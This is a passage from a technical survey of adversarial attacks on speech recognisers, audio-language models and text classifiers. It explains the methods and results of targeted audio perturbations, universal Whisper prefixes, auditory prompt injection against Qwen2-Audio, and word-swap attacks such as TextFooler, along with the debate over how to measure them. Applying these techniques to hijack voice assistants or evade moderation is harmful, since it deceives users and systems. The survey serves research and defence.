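Digital results are a fair guide to physical ones when the attacker has the model's weights and accounts for changes in viewpoint during the search. Athalye and colleagues' printed turtle was classified as the target label about as often as their simulated objects were on average, while their printed baseball was classified as its target less often. Two objects are too few for a precise comparison.

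Indoor success rates are a worse guide to outdoor ones when the attack must also transfer to another model. Indoors, the stop-sign poster did equally well on YOLO v2, the detector it was built on, and on Faster R-CNN. Outdoors, its success rate fell by 13 percentage points on YOLO v2 and by 46 points on Faster R-CNN. The stickers' success rate fell by 22 points on YOLO v2 and by 40 points on Faster R-CNN.

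Published transfer rates didn't predict which attacks would work best on production cars. The attack with the highest reported rate, 89.8%, fooled none of the four cars, although its inventors had fooled a commercial vehicle with it. The attack with the lowest rate, 18.9%, hid the stop sign from one car in all three runs. A digital transfer rate is therefore poor evidence of whether a car is vulnerable. A manufacturer would have to test the complete system over the car's whole approach to a sign, and check whether attacks make it detect signs that aren't there as well as miss real ones.

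## Speech recognition

A speech recogniser takes a continuous input, as an image classifier does, but it outputs a whole sentence. An attacker who wants a voice assistant to act on "open the door" needs every word of the transcription to be right. Causing any other error is easier but rarely useful. Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Audio Adversarial Examples* that an attacker gains little when a recogniser writes "test sentense" for "test sentence". Most research on speech therefore concerns targeted attacks. Before their paper, the best targeted attack, Houdini, could only produce phrases that sounded like the original.

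### From sound to letters

A typical recording of speech consists of 16,000 numbers per second, each giving the sound pressure at one instant as a whole number between −32,768 and 32,767. Five seconds of speech thus give an attacker 80,000 numbers to adjust. Carlini and Wagner attacked Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, which turns these numbers into text in three steps:

1. It divides the recording into 50 frames per second and measures how strong the sound in each frame is at different frequencies.
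2. A recurrent neural network, which carries information from one frame to the next, gives each frame a probability for every letter, for a space and for a special blank symbol.
3. A decoder looks for the most likely phrase, merging repeated symbols and then deleting the blanks.

For example, the frames "h h e l l – l o o" become "hello". The blank (–) keeps the two l's separate.

People speak at different speeds, and the training data don't mark when each letter occurs. Many sequences of symbols, called alignments, can therefore stand for the same phrase. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) deals with this by adding up the probabilities of all of them. Suppose a recording has three frames, and the network gives these probabilities:

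| Frame | n | o | blank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Five alignments produce the word "no": nno, noo, –no, n–o and no–. The probability of each is the product of its three entries, so n–o has 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.21. The five add up to 0.498. The CTC loss is the negative logarithm of this sum, here about 0.70, and it falls towards zero as the phrase becomes certain:

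CTC loss = −log( sum over all alignments of the product of their frame probabilities )

A 20-letter phrase without double letters has about 10⁴⁸ possible alignments with five seconds of speech. A program can still sum their probabilities quickly, because the alignments share most of their parts and it computes each part only once. An attacker can use the gradient of this sum to find how each of the 80,000 audio samples affects the probability of a chosen phrase.

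### The attack on DeepSpeech

Carlini and Wagner adapted their image attack. With δ for the perturbation and t for the target phrase, the search is:

minimise ‖δ‖² + c · CTC loss(x + δ, t), while the loudest point of δ stays below a limit τ

Whenever the search succeeds, it lowers τ and continues until it can't find a quieter solution. The search takes up to 5,000 gradient steps, or about an hour on one graphics card of the time. A single FGSM step could cause some transcription error but not produce a chosen phrase. Moving in the FGSM direction reduced the loss at first, but the loss soon levelled off. Carlini and Wagner attribute this to the conversion of audio into frequencies and the many rounds of recurrent calculation.

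They used 100 recordings from Mozilla's Common Voice collection and ten wrong phrases for each, and counted only exact matches. The attack succeeded for every pair. The average loudness of the perturbation was −31 decibels (dB) relative to the recording:

distortion in dB = 20 log₁₀(largest change / largest value in the recording)

A distortion of −31 dB means that the largest change is 10^(−31/20), or about 2.8%, of the recording's peak. If the recording peaks at 10,000, no sample changes by more than about 282. Each 20 dB decrease makes the largest change ten times smaller. An image budget of 8/255 is about −30 dB relative to the full range of brightness. In 95% of cases, the distortion was between −45 dB (0.6% of the peak) and −15 dB (18%).

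The required loudness depended on the goal:

| Goal | Average distortion | Share of peak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chosen phrase, from speech | −31 dB | 2.8% |
| The same, with a better loss | −38 dB | 1.3% |
| Chosen phrase, from classical music | −20 dB | 10% |
| 50 letters per second, the most DeepSpeech can output | −18 dB | 13% |
| No text at all | below −45 dB | under 0.6% |

Making a recognizer transcribe speech as silence takes the smallest change to the audio. This helps explain why longer recordings are easier to turn into a given phrase, since the attacker can silence the sounds that don't fit and keep the rest.

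The better loss in the second row works like the logit loss for images. CTC loss keeps raising the probability of letters that are already right, which adds noise for no benefit. The new loss ignores a frame once the target symbol is the most likely one there. It needs a fixed alignment, so Carlini and Wagner took one from a first attack with CTC loss. The quieter examples worked reliably only with a greedy decoder, which picks the most likely symbol in each frame. With a decoder that accounts for several alignments, the output was often close to the target but not exact.

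Random noise too faint to disturb the transcription of normal speech broke all these examples. Surviving such noise required about 10 dB more distortion, roughly three times the amplitude, and surviving MP3 compression required about 15 dB more.

### Hiding the change under louder sounds

Distortion measured in decibels is a poor guide to what people hear, because a loud tone makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible. This effect is called masking. MP3 compression uses models of hearing to discard masked sounds, and an attacker can use the same models to place a perturbation where the recording masks it.

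Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, did this against Kaldi, a recogniser in which a neural network estimates the probabilities of speech sounds and a separate search finds the likeliest words. Their attack first looks for the timing at which the target sentence best fits the existing sound. It then follows the gradient, but takes smaller steps at frequencies where the perturbation is close to the hearing threshold. Choosing the timing well mattered. In one test it lowered the word error rate, measured against the attacker's sentence, from 64% to 36%. (The word error rate is the number of words substituted, left out or added, divided by the number in the reference text, so it can exceed 100%.)

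With up to 5,000 gradient steps, the attack produced the exact target for 91% to 98% of recordings, depending on the setting. The 98% rate was for speech with a tolerance of 40 dB above the thresholds, which was the loosest limit on audible noise. The researchers fed all the recordings directly into Kaldi.

In a listening test, 22 people wearing headphones transcribed original and altered recordings. Their word error rate was 12.59% for the originals and 12.61% for the altered versions, and nobody made out a hidden sentence. In a second test, with 27 valid participants, listeners usually rated the altered recordings below the originals for sound quality, so the attack hid the added noise only partly.

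Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, came closer to hiding the noise as well. They attacked Lingvo, a leading recogniser of the time, with this loss:

recognition loss + α × average over frequencies of max(level of δ − masking threshold, 0)

The second term is zero wherever the recording masks the perturbation. Minimising both terms from the start was difficult, so the attack first finds a small perturbation that produces the target sentence, then pushes it below the threshold. It raises α while the attack is succeeding and lowers α when it fails. Lingvo transcribed all 1,000 adversarial examples as exactly the target sentence, but it transcribed only 58.6% of the unaltered recordings without a mistake.

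Qin and colleagues recruited 80 listeners online and compared their examples with ones from the 2018 attack on DeepSpeech, which they had rebuilt for the same target sentences.

| Listeners' answers | Unaltered | Without masking | With masking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heard noise in a single recording | 19% | 66% | 23% |
| Picked out the original from a pair (guessing gives 50%) | – | 82% | 66% |
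| Judged the recording identical to the original | 85% | 24% | 76% |

The difference between 19% and 23% is not statistically significant. People who could compare the two versions did somewhat better than chance, but the victim of an attack would normally have no original to compare with the altered version.

### Playing the sound in a room

Carlini and Wagner's examples stopped working when they came out of a loudspeaker and passed through a microphone. A microphone picks up the direct sound plus many delayed and weaker echoes:

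recorded(n) = h(0)·x(n) + h(1)·x(n − 1) + h(2)·x(n − 2) + …

Here x(n) is the nth number in the recording, and h(m) is the strength of the echo that arrives m samples late. The list of h values, called the room impulse response, depends on the walls, the furniture and the positions of the loudspeaker and microphone. An attacker can't know it exactly. Researchers therefore use expectation over transformation, as in the attacks on physical objects, but with simulated rooms instead of camera views.

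Qin and colleagues tested 100 recordings in simulated rooms that they had not used to build the attack. Neither their masked examples nor those from the 2018 attack ever produced the target transcription. Examples built to withstand echoes succeeded 63% to 65% of the time, depending on how loud the perturbation could be. The researchers could make 81% of these examples much harder to hear, with a success rate of about 50%. Listeners still noticed noise in 83% of cases, compared with 6% for the original recordings. The researchers did not achieve a fully working attack in real rooms.

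In *Imperio*, Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2019) played their examples in real rooms, again attacking Kaldi with full access to the model. They made 20 examples for each setting and counted those that Kaldi transcribed exactly as intended. The reverberation time is how long a sound takes to fade by 60 dB. The laboratory rows give the best result from three simulated echo lengths.

| Room | Successful examples |
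| --- | --- |
| Laboratory, reverberation 0.42 s | 5 of 20 |
| Laboratory, reverberation 0.51 s | 2 of 20 |
| Laboratory, reverberation 0.65 s | 2 of 20 |
| Laboratory, reverberation 0.42 s, with masking | 2 of 20 |
| Lecture room | 2 of 20 |
| Meeting room | 1 of 20 |
| Office | 1 of 20 |
| Office, loudspeaker outside the open door | 1 of 20 |

No example worked with the loudspeaker under a table in the lecture and meeting rooms. The perturbation was also loud in the settings that gave 5 successes out of 20. The speech was on average less than 8 dB stronger, so the perturbation had roughly 40% of the speech's amplitude. A success rate of one in ten may still be enough for an attacker, who can make many recordings, test them in another room and use only the best.

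Schönherr and colleagues conclude that simulating many rooms works better than tailoring the attack to the actual room. The word error rates support this, most clearly for speech, but the counts of exact successes are mixed. The general attack had more with speech (5 against 2), while the tailored one had more with music (2 against 1) and birdsong (2 against 0). Twenty examples are too few to show which attack works better.

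### Why targeted examples rarely transfer

Image attacks often work on models that the attacker has never seen. In *The Faults in our ASRs* (2020), Hadi Abdullah and colleagues tested whether the same is true of speech attacks. They trained several copies of DeepSpeech on the same data with the same settings, altered 98 recordings to produce 11 target phrases on one copy, and played the resulting 17,243 examples to the others. None of these examples transferred to another copy, nor did any of about 240,000 made with PGD. Some copies were trained from the same random starting point and differed only because graphics chips introduce small random variations into calculations.

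Some examples did transfer when the target was the second most likely transcription of the original, such as "Mary belittled a lamb" for "Mary had a little lamb". The transfer rate was 6.5% for quiet perturbations and 40% for loud ones that made the first model very confident.

In *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues built a much simpler recogniser for the spoken digits one to nine to find out why transferability is limited. They changed one part at a time and trained five copies of each version.

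| Change | Targeted examples that transferred |
| --- | --- |
| None | 42% |
| Learned layers replace the fixed frequency step | 60% |
| A convolutional layer replaces the recurrent one | 88% |
| One label for the whole recording replaces a sequence of letters | 99% |
| 30 words instead of 9 | 19% |
| Four digits per recording instead of one | 4% |

Transfer between speech recognisers depends most on the form of the output. A recogniser that gives one label per recording is a classifier, and adversarial examples transfer between such models almost every time. If each digit transfers independently 42% of the time, all four digits in a sequence will transfer about 3% of the time (0.42⁴), which is close to the four-digit result. The same calculation for a 15-word sentence gives about two in a million, before accounting for the larger vocabulary.

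Other researchers emphasize how the perturbation is made. *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) argues that examples fail to transfer because they fit one model too closely. It cites CommanderSong, an attack that added random noise during its search and transferred from Kaldi to the commercial service iFlytek. *The Faults in our ASRs* argues that the attack transferred because iFlytek was probably running a fine-tuned version of the same Kaldi model. The CommanderSong examples failed on DeepSpeech. How the perturbation is made and how similar the models are may both matter, since loud examples transferred about six times as often as quiet ones in the test with easy targets.

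Attackers without access to a recogniser's weights have had more success by exploiting the step that converts audio into frequencies, which is similar across recognisers. But according to Abdullah and colleagues, these attacks produced either a chosen text from audio that sounded like noise or garbled text from audio that sounded clean.

Self-supervised models, which first learn from speech without transcriptions, are an exception. *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations between Self-Supervised Speech Recognition Models* reports that targeted examples do transfer between them. In *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026), attacks built on self-supervised models that use CTC transferred within that family but not to Whisper, a recogniser from OpenAI. Whisper measures frequencies differently and outputs pieces of words instead of letters, so a change aimed at single letters in single frames has no direct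 equivalent there.

### Attacks on Whisper

Whisper has an encoder that summarises the sound and, instead of a CTC step, a decoder that writes the text one token at a time, each depending on the tokens before it. OpenAI trained it on a very large and varied collection of speech, which made it unusually resistant to ordinary noise.

Olivier and Raj (2022) found in *There is more than one kind of robustness* that Whisper's resistance to random noise did not extend to adversarial noise. They measured perturbations by the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the total strength of the speech and the perturbation instead of their peaks. At 40 dB, the perturbation is 1% as strong as the speech. An untargeted attack at this level raised the word error rate of the largest Whisper model from 1.6% to 34.1%. Random noise as loud as the speech raised it to 32.6%.

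Olivier and Raj also ran a targeted attack to make Whisper models transcribe speech as "OK Google, browse to evil.com". The first token was the hardest to change, so they gave it double weight in the loss. Success rates ranged from 53% to 100% across nine models, but each rate is based on only 17 recordings. Olivier and Raj state that they counted only examples with a signal-to-noise ratio above 30 dB, but the averages for the two largest models are 29.5 and 26.6 dB, so some of the successes counted for those models must have been below the threshold. Adding random noise to the input before transcription cut one attacked model's word error rate from 90.3% to 35.6%, but raised it from 3.4% to 9.6% on unaltered speech.

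These attacks need a new perturbation for each recording. Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Muting Whisper*, built a single sound of 0.64 seconds that an attacker can put in front of any recording. Whisper stops writing when its decoder outputs a special token that marks the end of the text. The attack makes this token the first one:

maximise the product, over all training recordings x, of P(first token is the end marker | prefix followed by x)

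The prefix's amplitude was limited to 0.02, or 2% of the maximum. On recordings not used to build it, the prefix left the transcription empty 97.8% to 99.7% of the time, depending on the model. A random sound of the same length had no effect. The prefix failed mostly on long recordings, and even then it cut the number of words by roughly half or more. It also worked on other collections of speech and when Whisper was translating. Raina and colleagues expect people to hear it as a short burst of static, since its energy is spread fairly evenly over all frequencies. Someone could use it to get hateful speech past automatic moderation, or to protect a private conversation from automatic transcription.

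*Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (Shen, 2025) suggests a low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies, as a defence against attacks that suppress Whisper's output. An attacker who knows about the filter could include it in the search for adversarial audio, because a filter has a simple gradient.

*GhostPrefix* (2026) describes a universal prefix that inserts a phrase the attacker chooses at the start of the transcription. The table compares its success rates with those of the two earlier attacks on Whisper's multilingual models. In all three cases, the researchers fed the sound directly into the model.

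| Model | Chosen sentence, new perturbation each time (2022) | No text, universal prefix (2024) | Chosen opening phrase, universal prefix (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| tiny | 82% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| base | 76% | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| small | 53% | 98.7% | 92.1% |
| medium | 65% | 97.8% | 97.1% |
| large | 82% | not reported | 92.6% (large-v3) |

The universal prefixes succeeded more often than perturbations made for a single recording, but their task was easier. The muting prefix has to control only one token. The 2026 attack counts as a success if the transcription begins with the chosen phrase, while the 2022 attack had to replace everything the speaker said. The text after the inserted phrase had a word error rate of 10% to 21% relative to Whisper's normal transcription, so a reader would see a mostly correct transcript with a false opening.

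Untargeted attacks can now transfer between Whisper and other recognisers. The attack in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) alters the features that a self-supervised model extracts from the speech, rather than adding noise to the recording. A vocoder, a network that turns features back into sound, then generates a new recording. Examples built on Whisper-small caused errors in smaller and larger Whisper models and in recognisers that use CTC, where most earlier attacks had little effect. People who transcribed the altered speech had a word error rate of 5.47%, so it remained easy to understand. Abdullah and colleagues tested whether a chosen sentence transfers, so their results don't contradict these.

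### Models that respond to speech

Speech-language models such as Qwen2-Audio take in sound and write a reply or carry out a request, so an attacker can target the model's behaviour without controlling a transcription. In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025) made perturbations that caused Qwen2-Audio to respond as if someone had said "Hey Qwen", or to act on a command to change a calendar event. They also played adversarial background noise through the air while other people used the model, which significantly reduced the quality of its answers.

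Newer attacks try to make such perturbations less noticeable or require less computation to find. *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (2025) computes a universal targeted perturbation using only the part of the model that processes sound, which avoids running the search through the much larger language model. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026) shapes the perturbation like an echo. Added noise usually contains conspicuous high frequencies, but an echo follows the frequencies of the original recording. Listeners are also used to echoes in rooms.

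Altered sound can also mislead a model that has other inputs. *SoundBreak* (2026) tested a model that answers questions about videos using pictures, sound and text. Altering only the sound lowered the model's accuracy from 95.6% to 3.9%, overturning about 96% of its previously correct answers.

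## Text classifiers attacked by changing words and characters

Researchers have mostly attacked text classifiers on two tasks, sentiment classification and entailment. A sentiment classifier labels a review as positive or negative. An entailment classifier takes two sentences and labels the second as following from the first, contradicting it or doing neither. In either task, the attacker has to choose which positions in the text to change and what to put there.

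### Estimating a swap from the gradient

An attacker who has the model's weights can make both decisions with one gradient. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, worked this out for swaps of single characters. Write e_old for the embedding of the current symbol and g for the gradient of the loss with respect to that embedding. Close to e_old, the loss changes almost in a straight line:

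L(e) ≈ L(e_old) + g · (e − e_old)

Putting in the embedding of a new symbol gives the estimated rise in the loss:

gain ≈ g · (e_new − e_old)

One forward and one backward pass give g for every position, and the estimates then require only multiplication. For the 20-token text in the earlier example, these two passes are enough to estimate how each of the 640,000 single swaps would affect the loss. Computing the exact losses would take a forward pass for each swap.

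Suppose the current embedding is (1, 0), the gradient is (2, −1), and there are two candidates:

- (1.2, −0.1) has an estimated gain of 2 × 0.2 + (−1) × (−0.1) = 0.5
- (3, 1) has an estimated gain of 2 × 2 + (−1) × 1 = 3

The second candidate's estimated gain is six times larger (3 against 0.5), but it is also ten times further from the current embedding (2.24 against 0.22). The estimate ignores the curvature of the loss. The resulting error grows with the square of the distance, so it can be a hundred times larger for the distant candidate. If the loss curves downwards with a second derivative of −1.2 in both directions, the true gains are 0.5 − 0.03 = 0.47 for the first candidate and 3 − 3 = 0 for the second, so an attacker relying on the estimate would choose the swap with no gain.

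Running the model on the few best candidates guards against this. HotFlip also recomputes the gradient after every change and uses beam search, which keeps the ten most promising altered texts instead of one. It treats inserting a letter as a series of swaps, because every later letter in the word moves one place to the right.

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip on a classifier that reads news stories character by character and sorts them into four topics. The attack could change up to 10% of the characters but could not turn a word into another word in the vocabulary. It fooled the classifier on more than 90% of stories, even when success required 90% confidence in the wrong label. Changing the last letter of "mood" to a capital P switched one story about Soweto from "World" to "Science/Technology". The changes hardly affected human readers, whose median accuracy fell from 87.49% to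 85.71%.

The classifier builds an embedding for any string of characters, so one wrong character can move a word's embedding close to those of unrelated words. For "pas!t", the nearest words were "pasturing", "pasture" and "pastor". Adversarial training with HotFlip lowered the attack's success rate from 98.16% to 69.32%, while adding noise to the embeddings during training lowered it only to 87.43%.

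Swapping whole words worked far less often. When attacking a sentiment classifier, Ebrahimi and colleagues required each replacement to be close in meaning to the original word and the same part of speech, and they did not replace very common words. With one or two swaps, they found only 41 adversarial examples, 2% of the sentences the model had classified correctly.

### TextFooler and BERT-Attack

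Later attacks on words reported success rates of 80% to 95%. The best known is TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, designed for an attacker who sees the model's scores but not its weights. Their main target was BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and that developers fine-tune for tasks such as these. TextFooler works as follows:

1. It deletes each word in turn and records how far the right label's score falls. If the score drops from 0.95 to 0.60 without the word "riveting", that word has an importance of 0.35. If the deletion changes the label, TextFooler adds the rise in the new label's score.
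2. It removes very common words such as "the" from the list and starts with the most important of the rest.
3. It looks up the 50 nearest words in an embedding space that places synonyms close together and antonyms far apart, and keeps those that are the same part of speech.
4. It tries each candidate in the text and drops those for which a second model, the Universal Sentence Encoder, finds the altered text too different from the original.
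5. If any remaining candidate changes the label, it picks the one that keeps the text most similar and stops. Otherwise it picks the one that lowers the right label's score most and goes on to the next word.

The search is greedy, meaning that it never goes back to reconsider an earlier swap.

The attack is much less effective without the ranking in the first step. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words at random positions, BERT's accuracy was 68.3% on short film reviews, compared with 11.5% when the words were ranked, and 80.8% on news stories, compared with 12.5%.

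*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) kept the greedy search but took candidate words from BERT, which was trained to fill in missing words. The attack measures each word's importance by hiding it instead of deleting it. It then gives BERT the full sentence and takes the most likely words at each position. The original word stays visible at this stage because if "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", "dog" would fit just as well. The attack then removes common words from the candidates, along with known antonyms when the task is sentiment. For a rare word that BERT splits into several pieces, it tries combinations of pieces and ranks them by how natural they look. These candidates fit the sentence better than those from a fixed list, but they can still change its meaning.

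Moustafa Alzantot and colleagues published a slower method in 2018. Their genetic search keeps a population of altered texts, combines the ones that come closest to fooling the model and adds new random synonyms, so it can undo a bad early swap. The table gives results against BERT, calculated from the accuracies that Li and colleagues report. Each cell shows the success rate, the share of words changed and the average number of queries.

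| Texts (average length) | Genetic search | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yelp reviews (157 words) | 68%, 10.1%, 6,137 | 93%, 12.8%, 743 | 95%, 4.1%, 273 |
| IMDB film reviews (215 words) | 50%, 4.9%, 6,493 | 85%, 6.1%, 1,134 | 87%, 4.4%, 454 |
| AG News stories (43 words) | 46%, 16.9%, 3,495 | 87%, 22.0%, 357 | 89%, 15.4%, 213 |
| SNLI entailment, second sentence (8 words) | 84%, 20.8%, 613 | 96%, 18.5%, 60 | 92%, 12.4%, 16 |

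Changing 4.4% of an IMDB review means replacing nine or ten words. Older networks were easier to fool than BERT. Jin and colleagues reduced one older network's accuracy on IMDB from 89.2% to zero by changing 3.5% of the words.

TextFooler's greedy search did better than the genetic attack in the table because TextFooler accepted looser synonyms. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) ran both searches on short film reviews with TextFooler's filters. The genetic search succeeded 95.0% of the time and the greedy search 91.1%. The original genetic attack required a cosine similarity of at least 0.75, where 1 means that two embeddings point the same way. TextFooler required only 0.5 by their account, though the TextFooler paper gives 0.7. The greedy search needed far fewer queries, at 77 per text compared with 3,226 for the genetic search.

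### Misspellings, added sentences and triggers

An attacker can also disguise an important word instead of replacing it. TextBugger, an attack from 2018, uses misspellings such as "fo01ish" for "foolish". A model that reads whole words treats an unfamiliar spelling as an unknown word, which in effect deletes the original, while a model that reads pieces of words gets different pieces. TextBugger fooled one IMDB classifier 86.7% of the time by changing 6.9% of the words. Ebrahimi and colleagues cite a 2017 test in which adding spaces or dots between letters drastically changed the scores of Google's toxicity detector.

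Some characters, such as the zero-width space, are invisible. Inserting them changes the sequence the model receives but not what a reader sees. Of all changes to text, this is the closest to the invisible perturbations used on images. Removing unusual characters before classification stops this attack, but real misspellings are harder to repair automatically.

In 2017, Robin Jia and Percy Liang attacked models that answer questions about a paragraph by adding a sentence to the end of the paragraph, without changing the existing text. The added sentence shares words with the question and looks like an answer, but does not answer it. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark that combines many kinds of attack on text, adapts some of these examples to a task where the model judges whether a sentence answers a question. On 57 such examples, a large version of BERT was right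 10.5% of the time and the newer DeBERTa was right 54.4% of the time. Nonsense can also distract a model, and the benchmark includes sentences followed by five repetitions of "and true is true" and questions followed by a random web link.

These additions are written for one text or follow a fixed rule. Eric Wallace and colleagues searched in 2019 for universal triggers, short sequences of tokens that cause errors when placed in front of many different texts. They used an estimate like HotFlip's, added up over a batch of texts:

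gain ≈ sum over texts i of gᵢ · (e_new − e_old)

A swap scores well only if it raises the loss on most of the batch. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts* (2020) reports that triggers made sentiment classifiers give a chosen label and reading comprehension models give a chosen answer. It also reports that triggers built on one model can work on others. Triggers are often gibberish because the search doesn't reward fluency. Similar searches later produced the suffixes used to attack chatbots.

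### Do the altered texts keep their meaning?

TextFooler and BERT-Attack are meant to alter a text without changing its correct label, and human readers checked this for both. For TextFooler, people gave the altered text the same label as the original for 92% of short film reviews and 85% of entailment pairs. For BERT-Attack, people's accuracy fell from 91% on the original text to 85% on the altered text for IMDB reviews, and from 90% to 70% for entailment. Many of BERT-Attack's counted successes on entailment were therefore texts that people also got wrong.

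Jin and colleagues asked whether the original and altered texts were similar, and short film reviews scored 0.91 out of 1. People may call two long texts similar just because they differ in few words, so Morris and colleagues asked the stricter question of whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 4 means "agree". TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and those of the genetic attack 2.70. In half of TextFooler's texts, a grammar checker found more mistakes than in the original. People who had to tell altered short reviews from real ones were right 69.2% of the time.

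They then tightened the filters until people agreed, on average, that the meaning survived. This required a similarity of at least 0.9 between the swapped words and 0.98 between the two texts, and no new grammatical errors. With the same search and the same model, the success rate collapsed:

| Texts | Success, original filters | Success, strict filters | Meaning preserved, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
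| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41, 4.06 |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05, 3.94 |
| Short film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37, 4.18 |
| SNLI entailment | 94.5% | 7.2% | not rated |
| MNLI entailment | 95.1% | 14.8% | not rated |

The word filter caused most of the drop in success. Removing it raised success again to between 53% and 87%, while removing the grammar check changed success by less than two percentage points. A better search hardly helped, since the genetic method reached 12.0% success on short reviews and used more than 4,400 queries per text.

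Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, went further and estimated how many successful attacks are valid at all. They showed people single swaps, each with a few words of context, and asked whether the change preserved the meaning. The average answer was above "somewhat agree" for 24% of TextFooler's swaps and 7% of BERT-Attack's. Most attacks change several words, so they calculated

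share of valid attacks ≈ sum over i of p(i) × qⁱ

where p(i) is the share of attacks that change i words and q is the chance that one swap is valid. With q = 0.24, an attack with one swap is valid 24% of the time, one with two swaps 5.8% and one with three 1.4%. Across four attacks, Hauser and colleagues concluded that 96% to 99% of the successes did not preserve the meaning.

That figure is less certain than the ratings behind it, because the formula treats the swaps in a text as independent. Hauser and colleagues think this makes their estimate generous, since a reader who sees several changes is less likely to accept them all. But the estimate could also be too low, because some texts contain many words with good synonyms and others very few. If a quarter of all texts allowed only good swaps and the rest only bad ones, a quarter of the attacks would be valid however many words they changed.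 The success rate of 5% to 15% under the strict filters of Morris and colleagues may also be too low, because, as Hauser and colleagues point out, those filters also reject swaps that people accept.

For *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang and colleagues first used an automatic check to remove altered texts that failed to fool two other models or changed more than 15% of the words. This removed 60% to 80% of the texts. They then had five people label each remaining text, and kept it only if at least four agreed and their answer matched the original label. TextFooler's success rate on short film reviews was 95.38% before this selection and 8.97% after it, and no automatic attack kept a rate above 11% on any task. People rejected roughly 50% to 70% of the texts they saw. This is closer to the true share of examples that change the meaning or mislead people than the figure of about 90% in the paper's summary,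 because the automatic check had removed many texts before people judged them.

Misspellings did better than synonyms after selection. TextBugger then had the highest success rate on three of the five tasks, and people agreed more often about its texts. The remaining examples were also hard for models that had not been used to create them. DeBERTa's average score fell from 92.67 on the ordinary tasks to 60.86 on the benchmark, which also includes distractors and examples written by people.

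People also have trouble fooling classifiers without changing a text's meaning. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), volunteers changed words by hand and were asked to keep the sentiment and sound natural. They fooled the classifier 49% of the time, but only 58% of their successful texts kept the original sentiment, compared with 90% of the unsuccessful ones.

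### Which altered texts should count

TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and BERT's label changed from positive to negative. This counts as a successful attack, but "negative" is a fair description of the new text, so it is hard to say that BERT made a mistake. Hauser and colleagues conclude that such attacks succeed mainly by "feeding poor data to the model" and that BERT is much more robust than the attacks' success rates suggest.

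Others would count an attack as successful whenever the classifier mislabels the altered text, even if that text no longer means exactly what the original did. Replacing "film" with "films" in advice to skip the film and buy the soundtrack made BERT label the sentence positive. The altered sentence is still negative, so the label is wrong despite the small shift in meaning. Whether a shift matters also depends on the task. Jin and colleagues note that changing "kid" to "girl" doesn't affect a sentence's sentiment but can change the right answer in entailment, because a text about a kid doesn't imply that the kid is a girl.

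The requirements for the altered text also depend on the attacker's purpose. Morris and colleagues give the example of someone sharing an illegal copy of a document. The recipients know it has been altered and don't mind, as long as they can read it. A student trying to get past a plagiarism checker also needs correct grammar.

When measuring how often a model errs, an altered text should count only if its correct label is unchanged, even if the wording is odd. By that test, TextFooler's own human checks suggest a much higher figure than the 1% to 4% from Hauser and colleagues, though still well below its published success rates on entailment. The ratings for grammar and suspicion bear on a separate question, whether people would notice the attack.

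An automatic filter can't settle either point, because the attack searches for texts that the filter misjudges. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari express this as a ratio. Let u be a direction in which someone could reword a text, uᵀAu the squared distance that the rewording moves the classifier's embedding, and uᵀBu the squared distance that it moves the filter's embedding. The attacker's best direction has the ratio

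λ = max over u of (uᵀAu) / (uᵀBu)

If the filter allows a movement of at most η, the classifier's embedding can move by up to about η√λ. With η = 0.1 and λ = 36, it can move by about 0.6. A stricter filter lowers η but not λ, and if the filter doesn't detect some rewording at all, λ is infinite and the formula sets no limit on the movement. They derived this for small changes, but replacing a word with a synonym can be a large change. They also cite 2026 work by Can Türetken and Leippold, whose paraphrases reliably fooled financial sentiment classifiers in commercial use while staying close to the original, as measured by a strong reference model.

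Defences against word swaps gave mixed results. Jin and colleagues added adversarial examples to BERT's training data, which raised its accuracy under attack on short film reviews from 11.5% to 18.7%. Morris and colleagues found no significant gain from a similar step. Hauser and colleagues trained BERT on random swaps of similar words, then combined its classifications of eight randomly altered versions of each text. This cut TextFooler's success rate on news stories from 85% to 4% and lowered accuracy on unaltered stories by less than one percentage point. An attacker who knew about the random swaps could average over them, as attackers have done against image classifiers that use randomness.

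### Language models used as classifiers

Developers now often prompt a general language model for a label instead of fine-tuning BERT. Many commercial services return only the generated text, so TextFooler lacks the scores it needs to choose word swaps. *Confidence Elicitation* (Formento, Foo and Ng, 2025) instead prompts the model to guess the label up to 20 times and rate each guess from "lowest" to "highest" confidence, then combines the answers into an estimated probability for each label. The attack replaces up to five words with synonyms, one at a time, and keeps every synonym that lowers the estimate for the correct label.

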